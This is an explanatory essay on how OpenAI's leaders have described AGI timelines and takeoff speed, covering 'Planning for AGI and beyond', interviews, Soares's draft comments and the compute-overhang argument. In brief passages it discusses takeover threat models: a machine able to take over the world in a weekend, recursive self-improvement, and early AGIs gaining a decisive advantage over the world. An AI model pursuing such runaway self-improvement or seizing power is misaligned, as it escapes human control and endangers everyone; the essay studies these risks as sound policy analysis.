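# What OpenAI's leaders have said about AI takeoff, from "Planning for AGI and beyond" to "The Gentle Singularity" and after

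## Timelines, takeoff and how to tell a change of substance from a change of tone

In AI, "takeoff" means the passage from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to far more powerful systems. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for an early AGI and a slow takeoff. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started, and by late 2026 he was calling for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself.

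Four people made most of these statements. Three are co-founders: Altman, who speaks far more often than the rest; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; and Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist until he left in 2024. The fourth, Jakub Pachocki, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. It matters a little who is talking and where. When Altman says "I" in an interview, he is giving one executive's opinion on the day, but when he and Pachocki sign a plan on OpenAI's website and write "we", they commit the company to something, or at least make it awkward for the company to deny it later.

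### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post, defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

The charter's definition is about jobs, and an economist could in principle check it by listing the things people do for money and counting how many a machine does better. Read literally, it covers plumbing and nursing as well as programming. There is no such list for checking the 2023 wording, "generally smarter". A system that argued better than every lawyer and proved theorems better than every mathematician, but couldn't run a warehouse, might well meet the 2023 definition and fail the charter's. So "AGI by 2030" can be two different forecasts, depending on which definition the speaker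 has in mind. Other researchers don't all accept OpenAI's definition, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, and there is no settled definition of intelligence. Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, prefers a series of levels to a single threshold, from "emerging", where it put the chatbots of the time, to "superhuman".

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental work, but OpenAI has not used the word consistently. According to Fortune, the company has talked of a system more intelligent than all humans combined. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* partly transcribes a 2023 interview in which Altman said that a system unable to add significantly to scientific knowledge is not a superintelligence. This sets a minimum requirement but does not define the term. In September 2025 Altman went further, telling the newspaper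 Die Welt that AI making discoveries humans cannot make on their own would "start to feel like" superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). This is a much lower standard than exceeding the combined intelligence of all humans, because a system could meet it in one science and be mediocre at everything else.

### Two questions, four combinations

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, while takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes on to become superintelligent. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, puts the start of takeoff at some threshold, often "human-level", and the end at a system that is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. A short or long timeline can be paired with a fast or slow takeoff, which gives four combinations. The years in the table are invented.

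| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2043 | AGI and superintelligence both in 2028 |
| **AGI late** | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in 2065 | AGI and superintelligence both in 2050 |

The top left and bottom right cells differ in how long people live with AGI before superintelligence arrives. In the top left they have fifteen years, which gives them time to pass laws and find out which safety methods fail, while in the bottom right they have a few months. Superintelligence arrives at similar dates in the two cells, 2043 and 2050, so comparing only those dates would miss this difference.

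Altman described the same grid to Fridman and picked the top left cell as the most likely good world, the preference OpenAI had published a month earlier. He also thinks the two axes affect each other, but one can accept the grid without accepting that claim.

"Slow takeoff" is easy to misread. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, admits to having long taken it to mean roughly that AGI is a long way off. Many people who used the phrase meant that progress would be smooth, without a sudden jump. Smooth progress could well lead to AGI sooner, because steadily improving AI would help build better AI years before AGI arrives. Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but those terms haven't caught on, at least among executives.

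### How fast is fast?

An AI takeoff has no agreed length. In the scheme from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as set out by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts rightly adds that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are "generally ambiguous". Three other uses of the term matter more for understanding OpenAI's statements.

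The oldest of them belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and spent years warning that AI would go "foom", a sound effect that stands for a takeoff of hours to weeks. In 2008 he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson, who later summed up the claim as a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement becoming able to take over the world in, say, a weekend. Hanson put the chance of one AI going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Later writers stretch the period somewhat, and *Foom & Doom 1* has "days, weeks, maybe months". Yudkowsky himself did not insist on a short takeoff. When Hanson imagined a foom lasting two years, in which the world might notice after one and destroy the machine, Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years. His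 concern was that one project would pull away from everybody else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the process takes anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one begins to measure.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working at OpenAI, proposed measuring takeoff by world output rather than by what happens inside the laboratory. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year span before the first single year in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest boom in recorded history. The argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first and it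 will transform the economy before AGI appears. History offers some support. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a span four times as long, and found them only before 3,000 BC.

One problem with the test is that economic output can lag behind technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually for years but barely affects the economic figures until shortly before it transforms everything. The figures would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly.

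Executives use the words more loosely than either of these writers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a "slower takeoff" is easier to make safe and that the final stages would probably go "pretty quickly", but gave no length of time for either. Altman told Fridman he was "very afraid of the fast take-offs". He later measured a fast takeoff in years, which is hardly fast on Yudkowsky's scale.

All three uses can be applied to one hypothetical takeoff, in which the first AGI appears in January 2030 and superintelligence in January 2033. In one version, weaker AI has already spread through the economy, and world output grows by 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 25% in 2030 and 35% in 2031. Output slightly more than doubles over those four years, then doubles again in 2032 alone. In the other version, AI is just as capable on every date, but firms and governments are slow to adopt it. Output grows by 3% a year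 from 2028 through 2031, about 13% in total, and then doubles in 2032.

| Use of the words | What makes a takeoff fast | The three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "foom" | It takes hours to weeks | Slow |
| Christiano's test | Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | Slow if firms adopt AI early, fast if they adopt it late |
| Executives' loose usage | It takes a few years, not decades | Fast |

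The AI is the same in every row. An executive who called the same three-year course a "slow takeoff" one year and a "fast takeoff" the next would have changed only how they defined the terms.

The researcher Tom Davidson built a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that people had called this kind of takeoff "slow" and that Davidson thinks the name is wrong. Progress can be frighteningly fast even without sudden jumps.

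### Self-improvement and deployment

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* explains it with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, growth at each moment is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve of compound interest, y = e^(mt). Human researchers improving AI are like the first investor, and AI improving AI is like the second. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to explode, and thought a gentle course in between unlikely. A commenter on the essay objected, rightly it seems, that the equation can't be used to predict speed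 without an estimate of m. At 70% a year capability doubles in about a year, and at 7% it takes ten. Limits outside the loop can also slow it, since a system may need more computing power than it has, or may have to wait for real-world experiments to finish. OpenAI now plans around the loop. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They also named an "automated AI researcher", a system that increasingly carries out the research itself, as one of the company's three goals.

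OpenAI's main answer to the danger of speed has been iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each. According to the 2023 post, this gives people and institutions time to adapt and to regulate, and helps the company avoid situations where it has "one shot to get it right". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first hesitated to release in 2019. He calls the worry about that model misplaced and adds that deployment is not the only safety strategy. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this kind of history. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage argues that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that the caution was part of it. The post on the Fridman interview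 asks why, if the aim was to give the world time, OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT and then wait two or three years before GPT-4. The strategy also assumes that there will be enough time between one system and the next to learn something, which would not be true of a foom over a weekend.

### Five questions

Statements made years apart, to different audiences, become comparable once one puts the same questions to each of them:

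1. When does AGI, or superintelligence, arrive?
2. How fast do things move afterwards?
3. What do the words mean?
4. What does OpenAI say it will do?
5. How dangerous is the transition?

A new statement is a change of substance if it answers any of these questions differently, and a change of tone if only its mood or emphasis is new.

Suppose the head of an AI laboratory says in 2030 that AGI is fifteen years away and that superintelligence will follow a decade later. In 2031 the same person says, just as soothingly, that AGI is three years away and that superintelligence will follow within months. This is a change of substance, because the forecasts for AGI's arrival and the speed of takeoff have both changed. Now suppose the head of another laboratory tells a parliament in 2030 that humanity faces its gravest test, then tells customers in 2031 that a golden age is coming. Only the tone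 has changed if both speeches put AGI in 2045, expect takeoff to last ten years, use the same definitions, promise outside audits before any release and put the risk of catastrophe at one in twenty.

The third question causes the most trouble in practice, because a forecast can change when only the definition has changed. Someone who used to define superintelligence as "smarter than all humans together", and now defines it as "able to make discoveries humans cannot", can predict it years earlier without expecting any particular machine to arrive sooner. The new definition is a change of substance, but the person's expectations about the world may not have changed.

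In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. A later essay that leaves this out does not withdraw it, since the author may still hold the view and have chosen a more cheerful subject. Specific promises are easier to track. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. If OpenAI dropped that commitment, anyone could see it. But the company also said in 2023 that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" with new models, and that caution could fade over several years without anyone being able to say when.

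## The February 2023 post: AGI soon, takeoff slow

OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT and less than three weeks before releasing GPT-4. Altman signed the post alone but wrote "we" throughout. He thanked ten people for reviewing drafts, including two OpenAI board members, two Microsoft executives and a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival lab. So he presumably chose his words with some care, and for a few months the post was the closest thing OpenAI had to an official position on takeoff.

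The post covers timelines and takeoff in two sentences. Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that "many of us" thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". On OpenAI's own page in March 2026, the passage is missing from the main text and seems to appear only in a footnote, even though it contains the company's argument that an early AGI is safer.

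### The argument

Altman first ruled out never building AGI. The possible benefits were so great, he thought, that society neither could nor should stop its development forever. That left the question of how to get there, and his answer has four steps:

1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. Short timelines make coordination easier.
3. Short timelines leave less unused computing power, which makes takeoff slower.
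4. A slower takeoff gives researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and gives society time to adapt.

Altman argued for a gradual transition partly because people are bad at predicting AI. Most expert forecasts had been wrong so far, he wrote, which makes planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. He gave OpenAI's own mistakes as examples. Its founders had not expected scaling, the practice of making models bigger and training them on more data, to matter as much as it did. They had also thought that a nonprofit could raise enough money and that they should release everything they made. Having misjudged its own funding needs, OpenAI had little reason to be confident about how schools or labour markets would react to AGI. On this view, people should encounter weak systems first, while the stakes are low, and write the rules as they learn.

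This supports releasing models in small steps, but not building them quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that somebody who wanted only gradualism would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February, and GPT-4 was on the way. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. To argue for building AGI soon, Altman also needed the claims about coordination and computing power.

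Altman gave no reason for thinking that short timelines help coordination, but he may have had computing power in mind. In a footnote, he counted it among the "gifts" of recent years that AGI seems to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world will know who is working on it. While only a few companies can afford to try, an agreement among them should be fairly easy to reach and to check. In twenty years there may be hundreds of them. This is a guess at his reasoning, and it fits awkwardly with what he said elsewhere. In January 2023 he had told the journalist Connie Loizos that competition is good "at least until we get to AGI", according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers that carries a copy of the post, didn't think the argument was crazy, but believed that ChatGPT had "massively"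 accelerated the race between laboratories. If so, OpenAI had both shortened timelines and damaged coordination. The commenter also suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do.

The claim about computing power depends on what Altman called a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that already exists but that nobody yet uses for AI. Suppose a company works out in 2028 how to build AGI, and needs nearly every AI chip it can buy to run it. To make the system ten times bigger, the company has to wait years for factories to make ten times as many chips. Now suppose nobody finds the method until 2045, after two more decades of chips being made for other purposes. Whoever finds it can rent a hundred times more computing power within weeks, so takeoff is fast. This is the only reason Altman gave for expecting an early AGI to bring a slow takeoff, though not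 everyone accepts that an overhang would work this way.

The last step depends on Altman's view that people would solve the safety problem "empirically". OpenAI did not expect to work out on paper how to make a superintelligent system safe, and Altman wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In the short term, it planned to use AI to help people evaluate and monitor more complex models. In the longer term, it planned to have AI suggest new alignment techniques, or ways of getting a model to do what people intend. If safety research works like that, researchers learn far more from a year of working with very strong systems than from a year of waiting for them. Somebody worried about safety could therefore want AGI to come early, because they would be trading years before AGI for more useful years after it.

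Alexander called this burning timeline now to get a little more timeline later, and he was sceptical of the trade. It works only if the companies that hurry today behave responsibly once the stakes are higher, and if governments respond sensibly when something goes wrong. The argument also fails if short timelines help with neither coordination nor takeoff speed, because the first and last steps, even if true, would then give no reason to build AGI soon.

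### What Altman hoped for and what he expected

In the post, OpenAI called an early AGI and a slow takeoff the safest combination, but did not forecast it. Altman gave no date for AGI and no odds on the speed of takeoff, and he said progress "could hit a wall".

Further down, Altman did make some predictions. He thought it likely that progress would continue past the first AGI, possibly at the pace of the previous decade and for a long time. He expected powerful AI to make the whole world progress much faster. He also wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". In brackets in the same sentence, he made his firmest statement about takeoff, which was that OpenAI expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly. He wrote "we" for this prediction, whereas he attributed the preference for short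 timelines and a slow takeoff only to "many of us".

Hoping for a slow takeoff is consistent with expecting a quick finish, but a quick finish weakens the argument from experience. A ten-year takeoff could consist of nine years of modest progress and a leap to superintelligence in the tenth. It would count as slow because of its length, but people would have nine years to learn about systems that could do limited damage and only a few months to learn about the ones that could do the most.

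Altman seems to have seen the problem, because his next sentence offers a remedy. He wrote that coordination among AGI developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. Developers might have to slow down even if the technical safety problems didn't require it, so that society could keep up. He therefore expected the shortage of chips to provide part of the slow takeoff he wanted, but developers would have to bring about the rest deliberately.

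### Promises about pace

In the post, Altman makes seven statements about how OpenAI or the industry might control the speed of progress. They differ a good deal in wording and in who would have to act.

| Measure | Altman's wording | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down at critical junctures | "will likely be important" | AGI developers, together |
| Limiting the growth of computing power used to create new models | "may be important" at some point | The most advanced developers, by agreement |
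| Independent review before training future systems | "may be important" at some point | Developers and outside reviewers |
| Independent audits before releasing new systems | "important" | "Efforts like ours" |
| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing one | "important" | Not stated |
| Government insight into training runs above a certain scale | "important" | Major governments |
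| Changing the policy of continuous deployment if its harms grow relative to its benefits | "would significantly change our plans" | OpenAI |

Only the last of these, about deployment, is a promise in the ordinary sense. Saying that audits are important is an opinion and doesn't commit OpenAI to hiring an auditor, though Altman did say that OpenAI would have more to say about audits later that year. OpenAI could keep the deployment promise by itself, but he didn't say what balance of harm and benefit would trigger it, or who would judge that balance.

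The limit on computing power would do the most to slow progress directly. Training a model with more computation generally makes it more capable. For example, leading companies that had been quadrupling their training computation every year might agree only to double it, so models would still improve, but more slowly. Altman proposed no figure. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested capping the yearly growth of capability itself, and Altman returned to agreed limits in 2026.

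Alexander compared the post to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He thought OpenAI had better reasons than an oil company for delaying caution, since early chatbots do little harm in themselves, but he asked who would decide when caution was due. The charter's promise to help a rival likewise doesn't say who judges whether the rival is close to AGI or safety-conscious. Alexander suggested that OpenAI publish firmer triggers so that it could not change them later. He still welcomed the post, and set himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether it had led to anything.

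Altman also offered OpenAI's legal structure as a reason to trust the company with decisions about pace. A cap on investors' returns was supposed to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit, and the nonprofit in charge could overrule the company's commercial interests. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI added a notice to the top of the post to warn readers that its information about the structure was out of date. The notice covers only the structure and does not retract anything Altman wrote about takeoff or slowing down.

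### The interviews

Altman had described the same two-by-two grid to Loizos a month before the post came out. When she asked how far away AGI was, he said the question got harder to answer as AGI got closer, because the transition would be blurrier and more gradual than people think. He called short timelines with a slow takeoff "the world I think we're heading to and the safest world", but gave no reason for either the forecast or the preference. One reader of the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* was surprised that anybody would think short timelines safer, and wondered whether it had something to do with geopolitics. Altman gave reasons later, in the post. This delay is consistent with the suspicion that he reasoned backwards from what he wanted to do, but equally consistent with his giving a short answer on stage and a longer one in writing.

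Altman made the same forecast in Forbes' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT*, an interview from early February. He didn't think OpenAI was "super close to an AGI". Over the previous five years or so, he had come to expect a gradual transition, "what people call a 'slow takeoff'", rather than a single clear moment of arrival. He thought nobody would agree afterwards on when AGI had appeared.

Altman gave the fullest version in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, the month GPT-4 came out. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman brings up the worry about a fast takeoff, and Altman adds, "Like in days." A little later Altman sets out the grid, using years instead of days, and asks Fridman which quadrant is safest. Takeoff might begin next year or in twenty years, and it might then last one year or ten. He adds that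 the choice of length could as easily be between one year and five.

Fridman says that starting now feels safer, and Altman agrees. He calls a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world". He is "very afraid of the fast takeoffs", and thinks a slow one is harder to get if timelines are long. It isn't clear whether "fast" means days, as in Yudkowsky's foom, which many researchers consider far-fetched, or a year, which is much easier to imagine. The grid is probably the better guide to what he meant, because he chose its numbers himself, and on it a five-year takeoff counts as slow.

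Altman's phrase "the most likely good world" is also more guarded than what he had told Loizos, because the likeliest of the good worlds can still be unlikely. He went on to say that OpenAI had "optimized" the company to have the most impact in that world and to push for it. OpenAI gave other possibilities some weight, but its decisions favored this one. Money and staff used to prepare for a slow takeoff can't also be used to prepare for a fast one, which was the kind that frightened him.

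Altman gave Fridman another argument for early release, based on Silicon Valley Bank's collapse that month. He said it showed how fast the world changes and how little experts and leaders understand it, and called it a tiny preview of what AGI would bring. According to the partial transcript in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, he was nervous about whether institutions could keep up. He wanted to release systems while they were still "really weak", because he thought it would be scary to have nothing and then "drop a super powerful AGI all at once on the world".

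At the end of March, Altman told Cade Metz of The New York Times that it would be a "very slow takeoff", the most confident forecast of the four interviews. *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (2023) quotes Metz's profile at length. That same week, more than a thousand AI experts and technology leaders had called on OpenAI and other companies to pause their work on systems like ChatGPT. Altman answered such critics by arguing that sharing the technology gradually is safer than developing it behind closed doors. He had accepted in the post that developers might one day need to slow down together, but he evidently didn't think they needed to yet.

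Altman predicted a slow takeoff in January, early February and late March, but in the post, written during the same period, he left the question open. Nothing obvious happened in those ten weeks to change his mind twice. He told Fridman that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 the previous summer, so he had known what it could do since before the first interview. More likely, "we" in the post had to cover colleagues with other views, or he sounds more certain than he is when he talks to journalists. The five-question test would count this difference as a change of substance, but it probably wasn't one, which is a reason to be careful when comparing an interview with a signed document.

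Altman's account of the danger changed less. In January he told Loizos that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", although in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI deciding to be evil. In February he wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. In March, when Fridman raised Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably kill everybody, Altman said there was "some chance of that" and that nobody had yet found a way to align a super-powerful system.

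### Soares's comments on the draft

Nate Soares, one of the ten reviewers, published his feedback to Altman in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He set passages from the draft beside his notes and the final wording, leaving out parts of the draft at Altman's request. Soares ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and like Yudkowsky he expected a sudden takeoff that would probably end in disaster.

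| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Final post |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker systems will "avoid" a situation with one shot to get it right | It doesn't help with the one-shot problems he expects | "Avoid" becomes "minimize" |
| If the harms of deployment grow, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" | Too vague | Adds "around continuous deployment" |
| Safety and capabilities often have to progress together | At the current ratio between them, or a slightly better one, "we die" | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
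| A sentence referring back to OpenAI's plan for alignment research | The plan basically fails unless early systems are already very aligned | Altman cut the sentence |
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Continuous deployment won't smooth out the sharp changes he expects | No change |
| The final stages will probably go quickly | Agrees | No change |
| A slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and developers may need to slow down together | Nice in principle, but deploying and hoping to learn won't do much to slow a foom | No change |

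Some of the edits closely follow Soares's notes, but nine other people and OpenAI's staff were also reading drafts, so not every edit can be credited to him. By changing "avoid" to "minimize", Altman conceded that some one-shot situations might remain however many products OpenAI released first. Adding "around continuous deployment" addressed a complaint about vagueness but also narrowed the promise. "Our plans" in the draft could have included plans to train new models, while in the final text OpenAI promised only to reconsider how it releases them.

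The final version also added the "generally smarter than humans" definition of AGI. The draft's opening sentence had mentioned AGI without explaining it. Soares had simply endorsed that opening, so the change must have come from Altman or someone else.

Altman and Soares both thought the last stages of takeoff would go quickly, but they disagreed about whether releasing products beforehand makes any difference. Altman thought each release gives the world practice that carries over to the next, stronger system. Soares expected a sharp change whose timing and size wouldn't depend on what OpenAI had released. If an AI crosses some threshold and begins to improve itself rapidly, the public's experience with chatbots won't slow it down and may not help much against it. He also guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, which would leave no later system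 to practise on. Evidence from weak systems can't easily settle this disagreement. Altman would expect a smooth run of releases from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it also fits Soares's view, because he expected the sharp change to come later.

Soares concluded that Altman had cut and reworded sentences to "admit more models", meaning more views of how AI might go, sometimes including Soares's own. But he didn't think Altman had engaged with the arguments enough to change his own estimates. Soares had hoped for a back-and-forth and didn't get one. He partly blamed himself, because he had mixed his objections with so much praise that they may have looked minor. He therefore published blunter versions, and wrote in one that OpenAI looked likely to be "on track to get everyone killed".

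Altman left the takeoff passages alone, but this is only weak evidence that he held the views in them firmly. He may have considered the objections and rejected them, or he may have been busy and fixed what was easy. His conversation with Fridman a few weeks later is better evidence, because nobody was editing him. He repeated his view of takeoff in full and used two of the revised ideas as if they were his own. He told Fridman that he wanted alignment to improve faster than capability, and that the only way he knew to solve the problem was to learn early while "limiting the number of one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios". *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* objects that limiting the number is not enough unless it reaches zero.

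## Does building AGI sooner make takeoff slower? The overhang argument and the chip plans of 2024

Altman wanted AGI to come early and takeoff to be slow, and in 2023 he argued that the first would help cause the second, because the sooner somebody builds AGI, the fewer spare chips there will be for scaling it up. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman had given a talk on this idea in 2010, which Sandberg summarised that year in *Why early singularities are softer*. They expected a slow takeoff if the bottleneck is hardware and a sudden one if it is a missing idea, and they found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

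Suppose the computing power available for AI grows fourfold every year, whatever the laboratories do, and AGI needs one key method that nobody has found. If the first AGI were built in 2030, it would need all the computing power a laboratory could get. Five years later, a laboratory could get 4⁵ = 1,024 times as much.

| Year | Hardware running AGI if a lab finds the method in 2030 | Hardware running AGI if a lab finds it in 2035 |
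|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | No AGI |
| 2031 | 4 | No AGI |
| 2032 | 16 | No AGI |
| 2033 | 64 | No AGI |
| 2034 | 256 | No AGI |
| 2035 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If superintelligence takes a thousandfold scale-up, it arrives in 2035 in both columns. The argument is attractive because the early start gives people five years with weaker AGIs before then, instead of the few weeks it takes to rent the chips after a late start.

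People in the right-hand column also have five years, which they can spend on safety research while no AGI exists. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, separates two claims that people often conflate: that a pause does net harm because it creates an overhang, and that a pause helps less than one would think. Altman was arguing for speed, so he needed something like the first, stronger claim, which requires a year spent with AGI to be worth more than a year spent waiting for it.

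### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that hardware grows independently of demand from AI. But AI companies are major buyers of advanced chips, and they would order fewer if AI stalled for lack of a method. Scott Alexander's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses a rough estimate that the world's computing capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows about tenfold in five years. If hardware for AI grew only at that pace during the wait, about ten times as much would be available when the method was found in 2035, rather than the example's 1,024 times.

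In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a technology that had stopped improving for some outside reason while its main input kept getting better, and had then caught up quickly. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. Jet engines had improved without demand from racing cars, which account for almost none of their market, whereas AI chips depend much more on demand from AI.

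Heninger's subject was a ban on AI research, and his search is decent evidence against a large overhang after one. It is less informative about Altman's case, in which there is no ban and researchers haven't had the right idea yet. Heninger mentions that possibility but sets it aside as a different concern.

The example also assumes that AGI requires a method nobody has found yet. Suppose instead that everybody already knows how to build AGI, but that it takes 1,024 units of hardware. AGI then arrives in 2035 however hard the laboratories work on new methods, and it uses every available chip. Takeoff is slow, but not because the laboratories hurried their research. AGI could arrive sooner only if the hardware supply grew faster.

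Altman seems to think the missing piece is a method. In a Reddit Q&A in late 2024, he said he believed AGI was achievable with current hardware, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"*. If he is right, the overhang has already begun to build. That is a reason to look for the method quickly, but also not to add chips before somebody finds it.

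Finally, the example assumes that an early start doesn't itself speed up chip-building. If AGI in 2030 makes so much money that investors rush to fund chip factories, hardware might grow tenfold a year instead of fourfold. The thousandfold scale-up would then take three years, ending in 2033. That is still much slower than a jump over a few weeks, but the early start now has a drawback, because superintelligence comes two years sooner than it would with fourfold growth.

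This last failure is the most likely of the three. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman says that progress in AI feeds further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and talented researchers, and providing tools that speed up research. He also doubts that a latecomer could use a huge stock of hardware all at once, because a laboratory does better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. So the late takeoff may be slower than the table suggests, and the early one faster.

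Another problem with the argument is that the first AGI may need far less than all the available hardware. Alexander estimated that OpenAI had used about one two-thousandth of the world's computers to train GPT-4. Most of the rest would have been unsuitable, but a company that found the key method in 2023 could still have bought enough hardware for a much bigger system fairly soon. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run it on about eight. With those proportions, a laboratory that had just trained an AGI could immediately run 1,250 copies on the same chips, whether in 2030 or 2035.

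A shortage of chips would also do little to slow an AI that improves itself through software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that find better designs and training methods for the hardware they already have, so they don't have to wait for new chips.

### Alexander's critique and the race

Alexander had already attacked the case for speed in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay that compared OpenAI to ExxonMobil. He wrote that an environmentalist would be pleased to read the oil company's promise of future caution, but would then have doubts. The environmentalist would wonder whether there is really one moment when climate change becomes a threat, and whether it hasn't come yet. They would also wonder whether the company will keep waiting for final proof so that it never has to stop pumping oil.

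Alexander thought that even harmless chatbots left safety researchers less time to prepare. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, had expected superintelligence in about 2043. After the recent AI boom they expected it in 2031, though he suspected they had over-reacted. By the newer forecast, researchers who thought they had twenty years had eight. He compared this to environmentalists planning to have solar power ready by 2045, only for ExxonMobil to invent a super-oil that would put the major cities under water by 2031.

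He then suggested three reasons OpenAI might think this a good trade. The first is that if the careful companies are two years ahead of the careless ones in the race, they can slow down for two years at some point, and they should save that time for when AI is dangerous and there is more to learn from studying it. The second is a version of the overhang argument. Researchers want as long as possible between an AI with an IQ of 200, which they might be able to handle, and one with an IQ of 1,000. If people find the efficient algorithms now, the first AI will have few shortcuts left to discover and will have to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. This partly answers the worry about software. The third is that some AI will eventually do something frightening enough to make governments act, and it would be better for that to happen five years before superintelligence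 than five months before.

Alexander doubted all three. Leads had not lasted. DeepMind thought it had one, but OpenAI caught up, and then Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The safety researchers he talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did.

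These are good objections to the first argument and to the value of the extra time, but they don't show that the overhang mechanism is wrong. If an early start slows takeoff, it does so whether or not OpenAI keeps its lead.

The race is a bigger problem for the mechanism. Alexander complained that OpenAI had been challenging everybody to a race since 2015, when safety advocates had hoped to let DeepMind go slowly and alone. Other critics blamed ChatGPT in particular. Altman had argued that short timelines make coordination easier, but a product that makes rivals hurry gives each of them more to lose by agreeing to slow down. It also leads them to buy more chips. By the summer of 2023 Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, was worth more than a trillion dollars, and Elon Musk was complaining that its products were harder to get than drugs. Such demand leads companies to build more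 factories, so the boom that ChatGPT set off probably made hardware grow faster, as in the version of the example where superintelligence arrives in 2033.

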